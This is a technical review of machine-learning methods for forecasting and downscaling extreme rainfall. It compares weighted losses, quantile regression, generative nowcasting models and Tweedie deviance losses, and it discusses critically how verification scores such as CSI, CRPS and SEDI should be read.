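Finer forecasts can catch more extreme rain but have a larger root mean squared error (RMSE). *Performance Evaluation of the WeatherEx Forecasting System (WFS) for Extreme Monsoon Rainfall* (2026) compares products with 4 km and 6 km cells for monsoon rain in the Indian state of Kerala. The 4 km product caught 24% of station readings of at least 200 mm, substantially more than the 6 km product, but its RMSE was much larger.

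### Counting heavy rain more

In *Deep Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2017), Shi, Gao and colleagues tried to counter the bias towards light rain by giving heavier rain more weight in the loss. They used radar images from around Hong Kong and kept only rainy days, but about 90% of the readings were still below 0.5 mm per hour and only 0.42% reached 30 mm per hour. Their loss multiplied the error at each pixel by a weight that rose in steps from 1 for rain below 2 mm per hour to 30 for rain of at least 30 mm per hour.

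They trained the same recurrent network with and without these weights to forecast two hours ahead. At 30 mm per hour, the weights raised the CSI from 0.071 to 0.178. Without them, the network did about as well as repeating the last radar image (0.069) and worse than a motion-based method (0.107). At 0.5 mm per hour, the weights made almost no difference. The weighted network's heavy-rain CSI had a standard deviation of only 0.002 over three training runs, so random variation between runs can't explain the gain.

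The flagged-days example shows what such a weight does. If a group of days has chance $p$ of 20 mm and otherwise no rain, and rainy days carry a weight $w$, Gneiting's formula for the best prediction under weighted squared error becomes

$$c = 20 \times \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + 1 - p}.$$

The fraction is the chance of rain after its odds are multiplied by $w$. With a weight of 9, the prediction on flagged days, where $p$ is 0.4, rises from 8 mm to about 17.1 mm. On unflagged days, where $p$ is 0.025, it rises from 0.5 mm to 3.75 mm. The average forecast is then 0.2 × 17.1 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 6.4 mm a day, more than three times the true average of 2 mm.

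The flood office's 10 mm alarm sounds on every flagged day, as it did with a weight of 4. In 100 days it gives 8 correct warnings and 12 false alarms and misses 2 wet days, for a CSI of 0.36. The weight reduces misses and increases false alarms, but it adds no information about the weather, because the office could have issued exactly the same warnings from the unweighted forecast by setting the alarm at 2 mm.

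Giving rainy cells more weight doesn't help the model locate the rain either. In the ten-cell example, a weight of 9 on the rainy cell raises the best forecast from 2 mm to 10 mm in every cell, a total of 100 mm when only 20 mm will fall.

Part of the Hong Kong gain may come from how the forecasts were scored. Shi and colleagues scored both networks at the same fixed rain rates, which favours whichever predicts more rain when both would otherwise predict too little. Some of the extra rain was probably justified, though. Their network predicted radar values on a logarithmic scale, which makes forecasts too low on average, as it did in West Bengal, and the weights may have partly corrected this. A fairer test would adjust the alarm level of the unweighted network until both networks forecast heavy rain equally often, and then compare their CSI.

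### Three quantiles on Dutch radar

van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon left the weights on rain alone and changed what the network outputs. They used SmaAt-UNet, a small U-Net with attention layers, which takes 18 Dutch radar maps from the past 90 minutes and predicts 12 maps for the next hour. One version trained on squared error and another on absolute error. The third gave the 50%, 90% and 95% quantiles for every cell and trained on the sum of their pinball losses, with half weight on the two upper levels.

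The table shows their results for rain of at least 10 mm per hour, and the last column gives the CSI at 20 mm per hour.

| Forecast | Heavy-rain cells caught | Warnings that were false | CSI, 10 mm/h | CSI, 20 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | 7% | 76% | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| Trained on absolute error | 11% | 68% | 0.092 | 0.036 |
| 50% quantile (median) | 14% | 65% | 0.117 | 0.060 |
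| 90% quantile | 46% | 79% | 0.174 | 0.107 |
| 95% quantile | 56% | 83% | 0.153 | 0.096 |

The 90% quantile forecast caught three times as many heavy-rain cells as the median forecast but gave more false alarms, the same kind of trade-off that comes with using weights. But the median forecast caught more heavy rain than the squared-error forecast, and a smaller share of its warnings were false. Lowering the alarm level would not normally improve both.

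The median also had the lowest MSE on the test data, at 0.0138 compared with 0.0151 for the network trained on MSE. So at least 8.6% of that network's error was avoidable.

The version trained on absolute error is a cleaner comparison because it is also trained to predict the median, so the two versions differ mainly in the extra quantiles. Adding those quantiles lowered the MSE by 14.3% but the absolute error by only 0.8%, which fits the suggestion that upper quantiles help the shared layers learn about heavy rain.

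I would not lean too hard on the size of the gain, however.

 van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon chose the weight on the upper quantiles by the median's MSE on validation data, a round of tuning that the other versions did not get. They trained each version five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so the spread between runs is unknown. They also kept only sequences in which it was raining on at least half the map at the end of the forecast hour. That removes most of the zeros, and a forecaster could not apply the same filter because it depends on the future.

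### Drawing several possible futures

Adding up the quantiles on a map doesn't give the total rain over an area such as a river catchment. In the ten-cell example, the 95% quantile is 20 mm in every cell, because each has a 10% chance of the storm. Each value is correct for its own cell, but the map as a whole shows ten storms and 200 mm of rain when there is only one storm.

Generative models avoid blurred averages by producing whole maps, each meant to show one possible future. Ravuri and colleagues built an influential early one, DGMR. It takes four radar images from the past 20 minutes, together with random numbers, and outputs 18 maps covering the next 90 minutes. Different random numbers give different forecasts. During training, two other networks are trained to distinguish these maps from real radar, one using single maps and the other using sequences, and DGMR is adjusted to produce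 maps that they classify as real. Blurred maps are easy to distinguish from real radar, so this training discourages blur.

Trained with only these two networks, DGMR made realistic forecasts, but they were only about as accurate as a forecast that leaves the rain where it is. Ravuri and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the average of several generated maps close to the observed rain, with more weight on heavy rain.

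*ForeSay* (Ling, Luo and colleagues, 2026) first uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and writes text, to describe how the storm will move and change. This description guides a second network that turns random noise into radar maps in ten steps. Eight forecasts share the first four steps, which settle the broad pattern, and then continue separately with fresh noise that varies the details. This takes 5.2 times as much computation as one forecast, compared with 8 times for eight separate runs.

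ForeSay then combines the eight forecasts by voting. It starts from one of them, adds heavy rain wherever at least two of the eight show it, and removes it everywhere else. The table gives the CSI at the highest rain threshold for each of six datasets.

| Dataset | Best rival | One ForeSay forecast | ForeSay after voting | Gain over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.136 | 84% |
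| MRMS (United States) | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 16% |
| SEVIR (United States) | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.146 | 22% |
| MeteoNet (France) | 0.268 | 0.275 | 0.297 | 11% |
| Shanghai | 0.303 | 0.322 | 0.339 | 12% |
| CIKM | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.194 | 13% |

Outside Sweden, a single ForeSay forecast performs close to the best rival, and most of ForeSay's lead comes from voting. The text description helps less than voting, which gave 0.127 on the Swedish data even without text.

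Requiring two votes out of eight means warning when the estimated chance of heavy rain is at least 25%. On separate Swedish data, the CSI was 0.176 with one vote, 0.174 with two and 0.127 with four. For a CSI of 0.176, Mason's rule puts the best warning threshold at a 15% chance, which is between one vote and two, so similar scores are expected. However, the forecasts covered almost twice the observed area of heavy rain with one vote, and about the right area with two.

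Voting raises the score even when it adds little rain. With three votes, the forecasts covered about the same area as a single member (0.70 and 0.66 of the observed area), but the CSI was 0.152 instead of 0.124. Averaging the eight maps makes the forecast blurry again. On the Swedish test data, the same eight forecasts scored 0.085 when averaged and 0.136 after voting. As in West Bengal, the average had to reach the full heavy-rain threshold to count as a warning, and a lower threshold would probably have narrowed the gap.

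### Are sharper maps better forecasts?

ForeSay's gains come with losses on other scores, and these losses are clearest in the Swedish results. The fractions skill score (FSS) compares the share of rainy cells in a neighbourhood on the forecast map with the share on the observed map, so a small displacement lowers the score only slightly. Higher is better for CSI and FSS, and lower is better for CRPS.

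| Model | CSI, 6.3 mm/h | CRPS | FSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowCast | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.927 |
| SDIR | 0.019 | 0.112 | 0.922 |
| LangPrecip | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.923 |
| ForeSay after voting | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.915 |

FlowCast and SDIR, which produce smooth maps, have the best CRPS but miss nearly all the heavy rain. ForeSay ranks fifth of fourteen on both CRPS and FSS. Its CRPS is the lowest at 5 and 10 minutes, when storms have hardly moved, but by 80 minutes it is 0.153, compared with 0.125 for FlowCast. Voting itself raised the CRPS by 6.8%.

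ForeSay produces a single map, so its CRPS equals its absolute error and the double penalty applies fully. On the CIKM data, its absolute and squared errors also grew faster with lead time than those of the two smooth models. This trade-off did not appear in every dataset. On the Shanghai data, ForeSay had the best absolute error, RMSE and heavy-rain CSI, and in Sweden it beat LangPrecip on both CSI and CRPS.

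The ten-cell example helps to separate a bad forecast from an unsuitable score.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS, summed over cells |
|---|---|---|
| Storm in one random cell | 720 | 36 |
| 2 mm in every cell | 360 | 36 |
| No rain | 400 | 20 |
| Ten maps, each with the storm in a different cell | 360 (for their average) | 18 |

A single sharp map scores badly even though it comes from the correct distribution. Ten such maps scored together have the best CRPS, and their average matches the best squared error. A poor CRPS for ForeSay's single map is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the eight forecasts behind it, which the published figures do not score as a set.

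*Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) explains that neighbourhood scores prevent the double penalty at scales smaller than the neighbourhood. They ought therefore to favour sharp maps, but Ling and colleagues argue that FSS tends to favour smooth fields. The model that leads on FSS has a heavy-rain CSI of only 0.009, so these FSS values probably reflect mostly lighter rain, where a smooth map does well.

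CRPS also misses some errors, because it usually scores each cell separately. Drawing the rain in each of the ten cells independently, with a 10% chance of a storm in each, still gives a CRPS of 18, but 35% of the resulting maps have no storm and 26% have two or more.

Ravuri and colleagues found this weakness in a network called Axial Attention, which predicts a separate distribution for each cell. Its CRPS was similar to DGMR's for single cells but clearly worse for rainfall averaged over larger areas. DGMR was also better than the other methods at forecasting the highest rain rate in an area. Scores for single cells can't show these practical advantages of sharp, coherent maps.

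Expert judgments also support this, though they are weaker evidence. Ravuri and colleagues asked 56 forecasters at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, to rank unlabelled nowcasts for accuracy and value, shown alongside the observed radar. The forecasters ranked DGMR above both Axial Attention and a motion-based method in 88% of the medium-rain cases and 89% of the heavy-rain cases. The neural networks had similar CSI scores, so the forecasters were responding to something CSI doesn't measure. That may partly have been how realistic the nowcasts looked, and the study did not test whether anyone issued better warnings.

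In *IRENE*, Camilletti, Franch and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating sharpness by training one network for Italian radar in three ways. The first version was trained on a form of CRPS with ten forecasts at a time, and its maps still lost fine detail as lead time grew. The second added a network trained to distinguish generated maps from real ones, as in DGMR. This restored the detail but produced too much of it at long lead times, which is an error even when the maps look realistic. A third version with a penalty on the amount of detail only partly fixed the excess.

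All three versions had a lower CRPS than DGMR and a motion-based method at every lead time, so sharpening did not remove that advantage. The comparison puts DGMR at a disadvantage because the team used it as already trained, without Italian data. After 90 minutes, DGMR's average forecast matched theirs on absolute error, but by then its rain had largely faded away. This is an example from a real system of how absolute error rewards forecasting no rain.

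The strongest evidence that sharp forecasts can also be accurate comes from StormScope, a generative model for the United States. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with WoFS, a leading physics-based system, on 929 forecasts from 2025, counting storms within 33 km neighbourhoods. For moderate to heavy rain 30 minutes ahead, StormScope predicted 75% of the events, and 75% of its warnings were correct. For WoFS, the figures were 47% and 55%. Both systems gave probabilities that were higher than the observed frequencies, but StormScope's were closer.

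StormScope uses satellite and lightning data as well as radar, so sharpness alone does not explain its success. Sharp maps can also differ greatly in quality. NowcastNet, another generative model, had a slightly better CSI than StormScope for moderate and heavy rain, but its storms broke into disorganised fragments in the case studies. StormScope did better at every intensity and lead time on a version of FSS that scores probabilities.

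Its advantage fades quickly for the most violent storms. Two hours ahead, both StormScope and WoFS caught about 10% or less of the strongest radar echoes, and StormScope's forecasts varied too little from one another. At that range, a single sharp map can show a convincing storm in the wrong place without looking as uncertain as a blurred map would.

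## Rain over Kolkata and Beijing: a loss function that allows for zeros

Weighting heavy rain more and adding quantiles both train a network to predict something other than the average. Another proposal still has the network predict one number per place and time, but replaces squared error with a loss derived from distributions that can produce exact zeros. The meteorologist Kieran Hunt argued for this change in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!* (2025) and tried it on two networks, one for Beijing and one for Kolkata.

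### Squared error and the bell curve

Suppose each outcome equals the prediction plus random noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread everywhere. If the prediction is $\mu$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the probability density of an outcome $y$ is proportional to $\exp(-(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2)$. Its logarithm is $-(y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so the model with the smallest total squared error makes the observed data most probable. Hodson (2022), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, calls RMSE optimal for Gaussian errors in this sense.

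Rain does not fit a Gaussian distribution. In the example with 20 mm on one day in ten, the mean is 2 mm and the standard deviation is 6 mm. A Gaussian with those values puts 37% of days below zero and assigns no probability to exactly zero. It produces 20 mm or more on only about one day in 740.

Hunt concludes that squared error allows negative rain, mishandles the zeros and penalises misses of rare heavy events too little. But the conditional mean minimises squared error whether or not the noise is Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption affects how efficiently a model can learn that mean from limited data. Squared error gives a 2 mm miss the same weight on a nearly dry day as in a downpour, although rain varies far more in the downpour.

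### A variance that grows with the mean

In the Tweedie family of distributions, the variance follows a power of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \phi\,\mu^{p}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a positive scale factor. At $p=0$ the variance is constant and the distribution is Gaussian. At $p=1$, with $\phi=1$, it is the Poisson distribution for counts, and at $p=2$ it is the gamma distribution for skewed positive amounts. When $p$ is between 1 and 2, the distribution describes the total rain from a random number of showers, each with a gamma-distributed amount. The total is exactly zero if no shower arrives, which happens with probability $\exp\left(-\mu^{2-p}/[\phi(2-p)]\right)$.

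The power $p$ describes whether wetter periods have more showers, bigger showers, or both. The average number of showers grows as $\mu^{2-p}$ and their average size as $\mu^{p-1}$. A wetter month therefore has mainly more showers when $p$ is near 1, and mainly bigger ones when $p$ is near 2. At $p=1.5$, a month with four times the rain has twice as many showers, each twice as big on average.

The matching loss is the Tweedie deviance. It is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a perfect prediction and the actual one, without the factor $1/\phi$:

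$$d_p(y,\mu) = \frac{2\left[(2-p)\,y\,\mu^{1-p} + (p-1)\,\mu^{2-p} - y^{2-p}\right]}{(p-1)(2-p)}.$$

An intermediate line of Hunt's derivation omits a factor of $y$, but the final formula, rearranged above, matches the one on TorchMetrics' software reference page, *Tweedie Deviance Score*. At $p=0$ the deviance is squared error. At $p=1.5$ it simplifies to $4(\sqrt{y}-\sqrt{\mu})^2/\sqrt{\mu}$, which stays finite when no rain falls but, when rain does fall, grows without limit as the prediction approaches zero.

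Differentiating with respect to the prediction, then averaging over cases with the same inputs, gives

$$\frac{\partial d_p}{\partial \mu} = \frac{2(\mu-y)}{\mu^{p}}, \qquad E\left[\frac{\partial d_p}{\partial \mu}\,\middle|\,X=x\right] = \frac{2\,(\mu-m(x))}{\mu^{p}}.$$

The average slope is negative when the prediction is below the conditional mean $m(x)$, zero when it equals the mean and positive when it is above. A perfectly trained network therefore outputs the conditional mean, as it would with squared error. This holds for any $p$, even if the rain does not follow a Tweedie distribution, because the deviance is one of the losses in Savage's theorem. On flagged days the best prediction is still 8 mm, so the flood office's 10 mm alarm never sounds.

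The network also does not learn how likely a dry day is. Hunt fixed $\phi$ at 1, so the network outputs only $\mu$, which a final function called softplus keeps above zero. Both versions of each network used softplus, so neither could predict negative rain, and the experiments do not test the complaint that squared error allows such predictions.

### Estimating the power

To estimate $p$, Hunt cut each rain record into blocks, 30 days long for hourly and daily data, and calculated the mean and variance of the totals in each block. Since $\log \mathrm{Var}(Y) = \log\phi + p\log\mu$, the power $p$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the blocks' variances against their means on logarithmic axes. It was 1.18 for five-minute totals from a gauge at the University of Reading. Daily totals gave values from 1.57 to 1.85, including 1.63 for Kolkata and 1.85 for Beijing in the global reanalysis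 ERA5. For monthly totals in ERA5 and a satellite record, the confidence intervals included 2. The power generally rose as the totals covered longer periods, but weekly totals had a lower power than daily ones in every dataset, which Hunt could not explain.

Part of the low five-minute value may come from the instrument. The Reading gauge counts the tips of a small bucket, so a short total is a count multiplied by a fixed amount, and counts tend towards $p=1$. Using radar and weighing gauges in Estonia, Tsoi, Männik and Rikka (2026, *Scale dependence of precipitation structure using Tweedie Poisson–Gamma scaling*) found that $p$ was about 1.5 to 1.7 for totals shorter than an hour and 1.6 to 1.9 for totals over 6 to 24 hours. It was highest in summer and lowest in winter, and for hourly totals the radar value was typically about 0.25 higher than the gauge value at the same station. They warn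 against applying a value of $p$ to another season, place or instrument.

The block method also measures a slightly different variance from the one relevant to the loss. The loss concerns variation among cases with the same inputs, but a 30-day block includes variation that the network can predict. A poor choice of $p$ changes how much each case counts during training, but not the target. Hunt leaves the sensitivity to $p$ for future work.

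### Two networks, trained twice

The Beijing task was downscaling, which means adding fine detail to a coarse map. Hunt averaged hourly ERA5 rain over 1° cells, roughly 100 km across, and trained a diffusion model to recover the original 0.25° map from the coarse map and the terrain. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, estimating the clean map at each step. Hunt trained it on data from 1980 to 2016, and the scores are for August 2018.

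For Kolkata, a recurrent network took four half-hourly satellite rain maps and predicted the next one. To forecast two hours ahead, Hunt fed each prediction back in as if it were an observation. The training data ran from June 2014 to May 2017, and the test month was again August 2018.

| Measure | Squared-error version | Tweedie version |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, mean absolute error where it rained (mm/h) | 0.415 | 0.410 |
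| Beijing, dry cells predicted dry | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Beijing, cells above the 99th percentile caught | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| Kolkata after 30 minutes, mean absolute error where it rained (mm) | 0.452 | 0.444 |
| Kolkata after 30 minutes, dry cells predicted dry | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Kolkata after two hours, dry cells predicted dry | 70.1% | 79.1% |

In Kolkata, the Tweedie version's error where it rained was 2% lower at the first step and 16% lower at the fourth.

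The only significant difference in Beijing was the share of heavy-rain cells caught. Hunt gives no false-alarm rate, and a network can catch more heavy rain by predicting more of it. The two versions had almost identical distributions of rain amounts, but this comparison is a weak check on the top 1%. Hunt used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Putting 1.2% of cells above the threshold instead of 1% would add only about 0.0002 to it.

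The Kolkata result is stronger. The Tweedie version made smaller errors where it rained and also produced less false drizzle, so predicting more rain everywhere can't explain the improvement. These gains are not specific to heavy rain, however. Hunt also measured how much of the extreme rain the Kolkata networks predicted, but claims no improvement on that measure.

Hunt reports no repeat runs with different random seeds, so some of the differences could be chance. The baseline was also trained on the root of the MSE, in batches of 16 or 32 examples. Taking the root doesn't change which model is best when the loss is computed over a whole dataset, but it does when the loss is computed batch by batch. The root divides each batch's influence on training by that batch's RMSE, so a batch with an RMSE of 10 is scaled down ten times as much as one with an RMSE of 1. Batches with badly missed storms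 therefore count for less than under ordinary MSE, which may have pushed the baseline's heavy-rain predictions a little below the mean.

### Rare large misses count for less

Hunt attributes the Beijing gain to a loss that handles heavy rain better, arguing that squared error penalises misses on heavy rain too little. The formulas mostly imply the opposite, as a few example misses at $p=1.5$ show.

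| Rain (mm) | Prediction (mm) | Squared error | Tweedie deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9,801 | 324 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 361 | 48 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 400 | 765 |

Under squared error, the penalty for predicting 1 mm before a 100 mm storm is 12,100 times the penalty for predicting 0.1 mm before 1 mm of rain, compared with 55 times under the Tweedie deviance. Rare large misses therefore dominate the loss less after switching to Tweedie.

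Hunt's argument still has some merit. Lowering the prediction from 1 mm to 0.01 mm before a 20 mm storm barely changes the squared error but raises the deviance sixteenfold. On flagged days, predicting 4 mm below the mean also adds about three times as much expected deviance as predicting 4 mm above it, whereas both add the same expected squared error. An imperfect network may therefore err on the high side, which would help it catch heavy rain.

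Because both losses have the same ideal output, though, the gains must come from how networks learn from limited data. Under squared error, each training case influences the prediction in proportion to its error, $\mu-y$. The deviance divides that influence by $\mu^{p}$, which is proportional to the variance expected at that prediction, so cases with noisier outcomes count less.

Fitting with the deviance can require much less data than fitting with squared error. For example, a model might have one adjustable number that scales a fixed pattern of 8 mm on flagged days and 0.5 mm on the others. If the variance really grows as $\mu^{1.5}$, it is 64 times as large on flagged days, and the deviance gives the same accuracy from 100 days as squared error gives from about 194. If the variance were the same on all days, squared error would be more efficient.

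The Kolkata results fit this explanation. A prediction that is 0.18 mm too high adds the same squared error whether the true mean is 0.02 mm or 20 mm. At $p=1.5$, the same error adds over 2,000 times as much expected deviance in the nearly dry case as in the 20 mm case, so training corrects false drizzle much more strongly. Predicting less drizzle at the first step also feeds less back into the network, which would explain why the advantage grew.

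The amounts of data are also consistent with this explanation, since Kolkata had the broader gains with about 53,000 maps for training, compared with Beijing's 324,000 or so. But the tasks differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive. A direct test would be to train both versions on increasing amounts of data and see whether the gap between them closes.

### Modelling occurrence and amount separately

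Another way to allow for zeros is to split the problem in two. In a 1971 study of demand for durable goods, the economist John Cragg introduced what statisticians now call a hurdle model. One part gives the probability of a non-zero value, and the other gives the distribution of values above zero. Diane Lambert's 1992 zero-inflated Poisson model, for manufacturing defects, differs slightly in that some items come from a process that never produces defects, while the rest have a Poisson count, which can also be zero. For rain amounts the two approaches are the same, because a gamma distribution never gives exactly zero.

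If $q(x)$ is the chance of rain and $a(x)$ is the average amount when it rains, then

$$E[Y \mid X=x] = q(x)\,a(x).$$

On flagged days, multiplying the two parts gives 0.4 × 20 = 8 mm, which is the conditional mean and does not trigger the alarm. The two parts are useful separately because a flood office can act on a 40% chance of 20 mm.

Some systems first turn the probability of rain into a yes or no, often at a 50% threshold, and then output either the full wet-day amount or nothing. Zhang, Zhuge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hurdle–IMDL* that this stops uncertainty from passing between the two stages. In the example, flagged days get 0 mm instead of 8 mm, so every prediction becomes zero and the MSE rises from 27 to 40. A day with a 60% chance of rain would get 20 mm instead of 12 mm.

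The two outputs are easy to confuse. In *From Drops to Grid*, Pablos Sarabia, Nyborg and colleagues (2026) map rain over Denmark from private weather stations and radar, using a network that gives a rain probability and a gamma distribution for the amount. They round the probability to 0 or 1 before multiplying it by the gamma distribution's mean, but still call the product the expected value. Their formulas give a cell with a 40% chance of rain a mean and variance of zero, as if it were certain to stay dry.

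Zhang and colleagues multiply the parts without rounding but change the target in another way. They estimate hourly rain over eastern China from infrared satellite images. One network outputs both the chance of no rain and the centre of a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution of values whose logarithms are Gaussian. For telling rain from no rain, using one network instead of two raised the equitable threat score from 0.10 to 0.33. This score is a form of CSI that discounts hits expected by chance.

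The other half of the method, inversion model debiasing learning (IMDL), deals with the rarity of heavy rain. It treats the distribution of rain for a given image as the product of two factors. The first is how common each amount of rain is overall. The second is how likely each amount would be, given the image, if all amounts were equally common. Training fits the product to the data, but the final estimate uses only the second factor.

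That estimate leaves out, by design, how rare heavy rain is. With the published settings, when the method outputs 30 mm per hour in a cell where rain is certain, its fitted distribution for the real climate has a mean of only about 16 mm per hour. As expected from these higher outputs, the method detects more heavy rain. At 30 mm per hour, its equitable threat score was above 0.1, while five other methods, including networks trained on plain and weighted squared error, scored close to zero.

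With IMDL, the same hurdle network caught more heavy rain and underestimated it less than without IMDL, but it gave more false alarms and made slightly larger errors when light rain was included. Much of the improvement on heavy rain therefore came from the new target, beyond the effect of splitting the prediction into occurrence and amount. Forecasts from all the methods also had to reach the same fixed threshold, as in West Bengal.

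### Tweedie losses combined with other changes

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Extreme Transformer*, forecast daily rain in South Australia, where 80% of days in their data are dry. They use a Tweedie loss, weight dry days a quarter as much as wet ones, direct the network's attention towards past wet days and add tiny random amounts to the zeros during training. The dry-day weight alone changes the best prediction. Gneiting's formula for weighted squared error also holds for the Tweedie deviance, so the best prediction on flagged days is again about 14.5 mm, as with a fourfold weight on wet days.

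In forecasts for the next 96 days, replacing the Tweedie loss with a standard one raised the MSE from 0.532 to 0.650. Removing the random amounts, typically about 0.01 mm, raised it even more, to 0.665. Amounts that small carry no information about the weather, so these comparisons probably reflect how well each version happened to train. Gao and colleagues also report an MSE of 0.580 over the next 720 days, compared with 0.760 for the best rival. Daily weather is unpredictable beyond about two weeks, so a better loss is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

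*Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* (2026) combines the Tweedie loss with extra weight on heavy rain to correct forecasts at 18 Japanese sites, using decision trees instead of a neural network. The developers tuned $p$ and the weights at each site to maximise CSI while keeping the number of predicted events close to the number observed. For 10 mm in three hours, the squared-error version predicted 43% as many events as occurred and had a CSI of 0.197. The weighted Tweedie version predicted 98% as many and had a CSI of 0.252, about the same as the weather agency's corrected forecast (0.249).

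Lowering the squared-error version's threshold would also have produced more warnings, so it is unclear how much the Tweedie loss itself contributed to this gap. In preliminary runs at a few sites, Tweedie and the weights together performed better than either alone. The benefit varied widely by location. At the same 10 mm threshold, CSI rose from 0.149 to 0.340 in Saitama but only from 0.027 to 0.047 in Kamikawa.

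Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *MZ-Rain*. They forecast hourly rain up to six hours ahead at six stations on six continents. They kept the same encoder, changed the output and loss step by step, and averaged results over five training runs. CSI here is for rain above 0.1 mm per hour.

| Version | MSE | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression loss | 1.725 | 0.289 |
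| Tweedie loss | 1.666 | 0.303 |
| Tweedie loss, with rain or no rain as a side task | 1.629 | 0.317 |
| Tweedie loss, with a learned scaling of the amount | 1.617 | 0.312 |
| Full model | 1.593 | 0.324 |

The Tweedie loss alone lowered the MSE by 3.4%. No loss can give a lower MSE than squared error when training is perfect, so this supports the idea that the deviance helps a network learn the same mean from limited data. The size of the effect is less certain. The full model's loss still includes both squared and absolute error, and if the ordinary loss did too, part of the gain came from removing absolute error, which shifts predictions towards the median.

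The side task estimates the chance of rain and improves the forecast only by shaping the features that both outputs share. MZ-Rain does not multiply the predicted amount by that chance. The network also outputs a value of $p$ for each forecast, but the loss leaves out the terms that would tie $p$ to the actual variance, so this value does not estimate the variance law.

Better inputs mattered more than the Tweedie loss. Removing the data on where winds bring moisture together lowered the full model's CSI from 0.324 to 0.296, a drop about twice as large as the gain from Tweedie alone. None of the changes did much for the most extreme rain. Only the New Zealand station had hours above 50 mm in the test data, and the average error in those hours was 68.8 mm, compared with 69.5 mm for the best competing model.

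## Extreme rain in Florida, California and Texas: predicting high quantiles

A network trained with a Tweedie loss still predicts the conditional mean, so its single output reaches 200 mm only when the inputs make that much rain likely. Najafi, Lagerwall and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling*, instead trained separate outputs for very high quantiles, up to 99.9%. In Florida, the top output of their network, Q-SRDRN, reached 200 mm in 1,598 of the 2,111 cases where that much rain fell in a day, compared with 88 for a single-output network. But a 99.9% quantile should be higher than the actual rainfall in almost every case, so a high hit count proves little unless false alarms are counted too.

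### From 25 km cells to 4 km cells

Climate models and global reanalyses describe the weather in cells tens of kilometres wide, which is too coarse to show which town or river basin a storm hit. Downscaling estimates the finer pattern. A detailed physical model of the region can do this but needs a lot of computation. Statistical downscaling learns the relation between coarse weather and local rain from past days, and runs orders of magnitude faster, according to Bailie, Koh and colleagues (2024) in *Quantile-Regression-Ensemble*. They also note that neural networks used for downscaling often underestimate extremes. Their method, which they tested on New Zealand, trains separate networks on days with different amounts of total rain, then adds up the predictions using weights from another network. If those weights were the true probabilities of each kind of day, the sum would be the conditional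 mean again.

Najafi and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate rain in the 4 km cells of PRISM, a gridded record of US rainfall. Its inputs were 15 variables from the ERA5 reanalysis in 25 km cells, including wind, temperature, cloud and rainfall. The inputs and outputs are from the same day, so the network adds spatial detail and does not forecast. The training data covered about 12,400 days from 1980 to 2013.

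Their baseline, SRDRN, has one output and is trained with a weighted absolute error. The weight is 0.1 for a dry cell and rises in proportion to the rain, to a maximum of 2 at 23.4 mm. The best prediction is therefore a weighted median, the value with half the total weight on each side. In the earlier example of 20 mm or nothing, a wet day would get 17 times the weight of a dry one, and the best prediction would jump from 0 to 20 mm once the chance of rain passed about 5.5%. This probably explains why the baseline's average in Florida was 43% too high (5.94 mm a day against 4.14 mm).

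The same weights barely distinguish heavy rain from extreme rain. On a day when every plausible outcome is above 23.4 mm, all outcomes get the same weight, so the target is the ordinary median. In *Customized deep learning for precipitation bias correction and downscaling*, Wang, Tian and Carroll (2023) let their weights increase with rainfall up to 100 mm per hour, and the weighted versions did notably better than the unweighted ones on the northern Gulf coast. When Najafi and colleagues raised their cap on the weights from 2 to 5, the predicted mean rose by 72.5%.

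Q-SRDRN keeps the baseline's encoder but replaces the output layer with four outputs, trained with pinball loss, that estimate the 50%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% quantiles. Each output has its own filters, and the network keeps the quantiles in order by the same method as in West Bengal.

### False alarms behind the hits

An event here is one 4 km cell with at least 200 mm of rain on one day. In Texas, the baseline caught 2 of 10,720 events and the 99.9% quantile output caught 8,776. In California, the baseline caught 54 of 537 events and the 99.9% quantile output caught 534.

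Najafi and colleagues give no false-alarm counts for these results. Their main score is the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI), which Ferro and Stephenson (2011) proposed in *Extremal Dependence Indices* because most scores for yes/no events drift towards fixed values, often zero, as the events become rarer. Write $H$ for the share of events that the forecasts caught and $F$ for the share of non-events that drew a warning. Then

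$$\mathrm{SEDI}=\frac{\ln F-\ln H-\ln(1-F)+\ln(1-H)}{\ln F+\ln H+\ln(1-F)+\ln(1-H)}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and random warnings get 0. The paper gives SEDI, the hits and the number of cell-days tested, so we can solve the formula for $F$ and estimate the number of false alarms. The results below are for Florida, with 11.6 million cell-days.

| Florida, 200 mm in a day | Events caught (of 2,111) | False alarms (estimated) | SEDI | CSI (estimated) |
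|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88 | 140 | 0.564 | 0.04 |
| Median output | 14 | 80 | 0.405 | 0.01 |
| 95% output | 899 | 1,900 | 0.831 | 0.22 |
| 99% output | 1,309 | 5,000 | 0.896 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% output | 1,598 | 17,000 | 0.932 | 0.08 |

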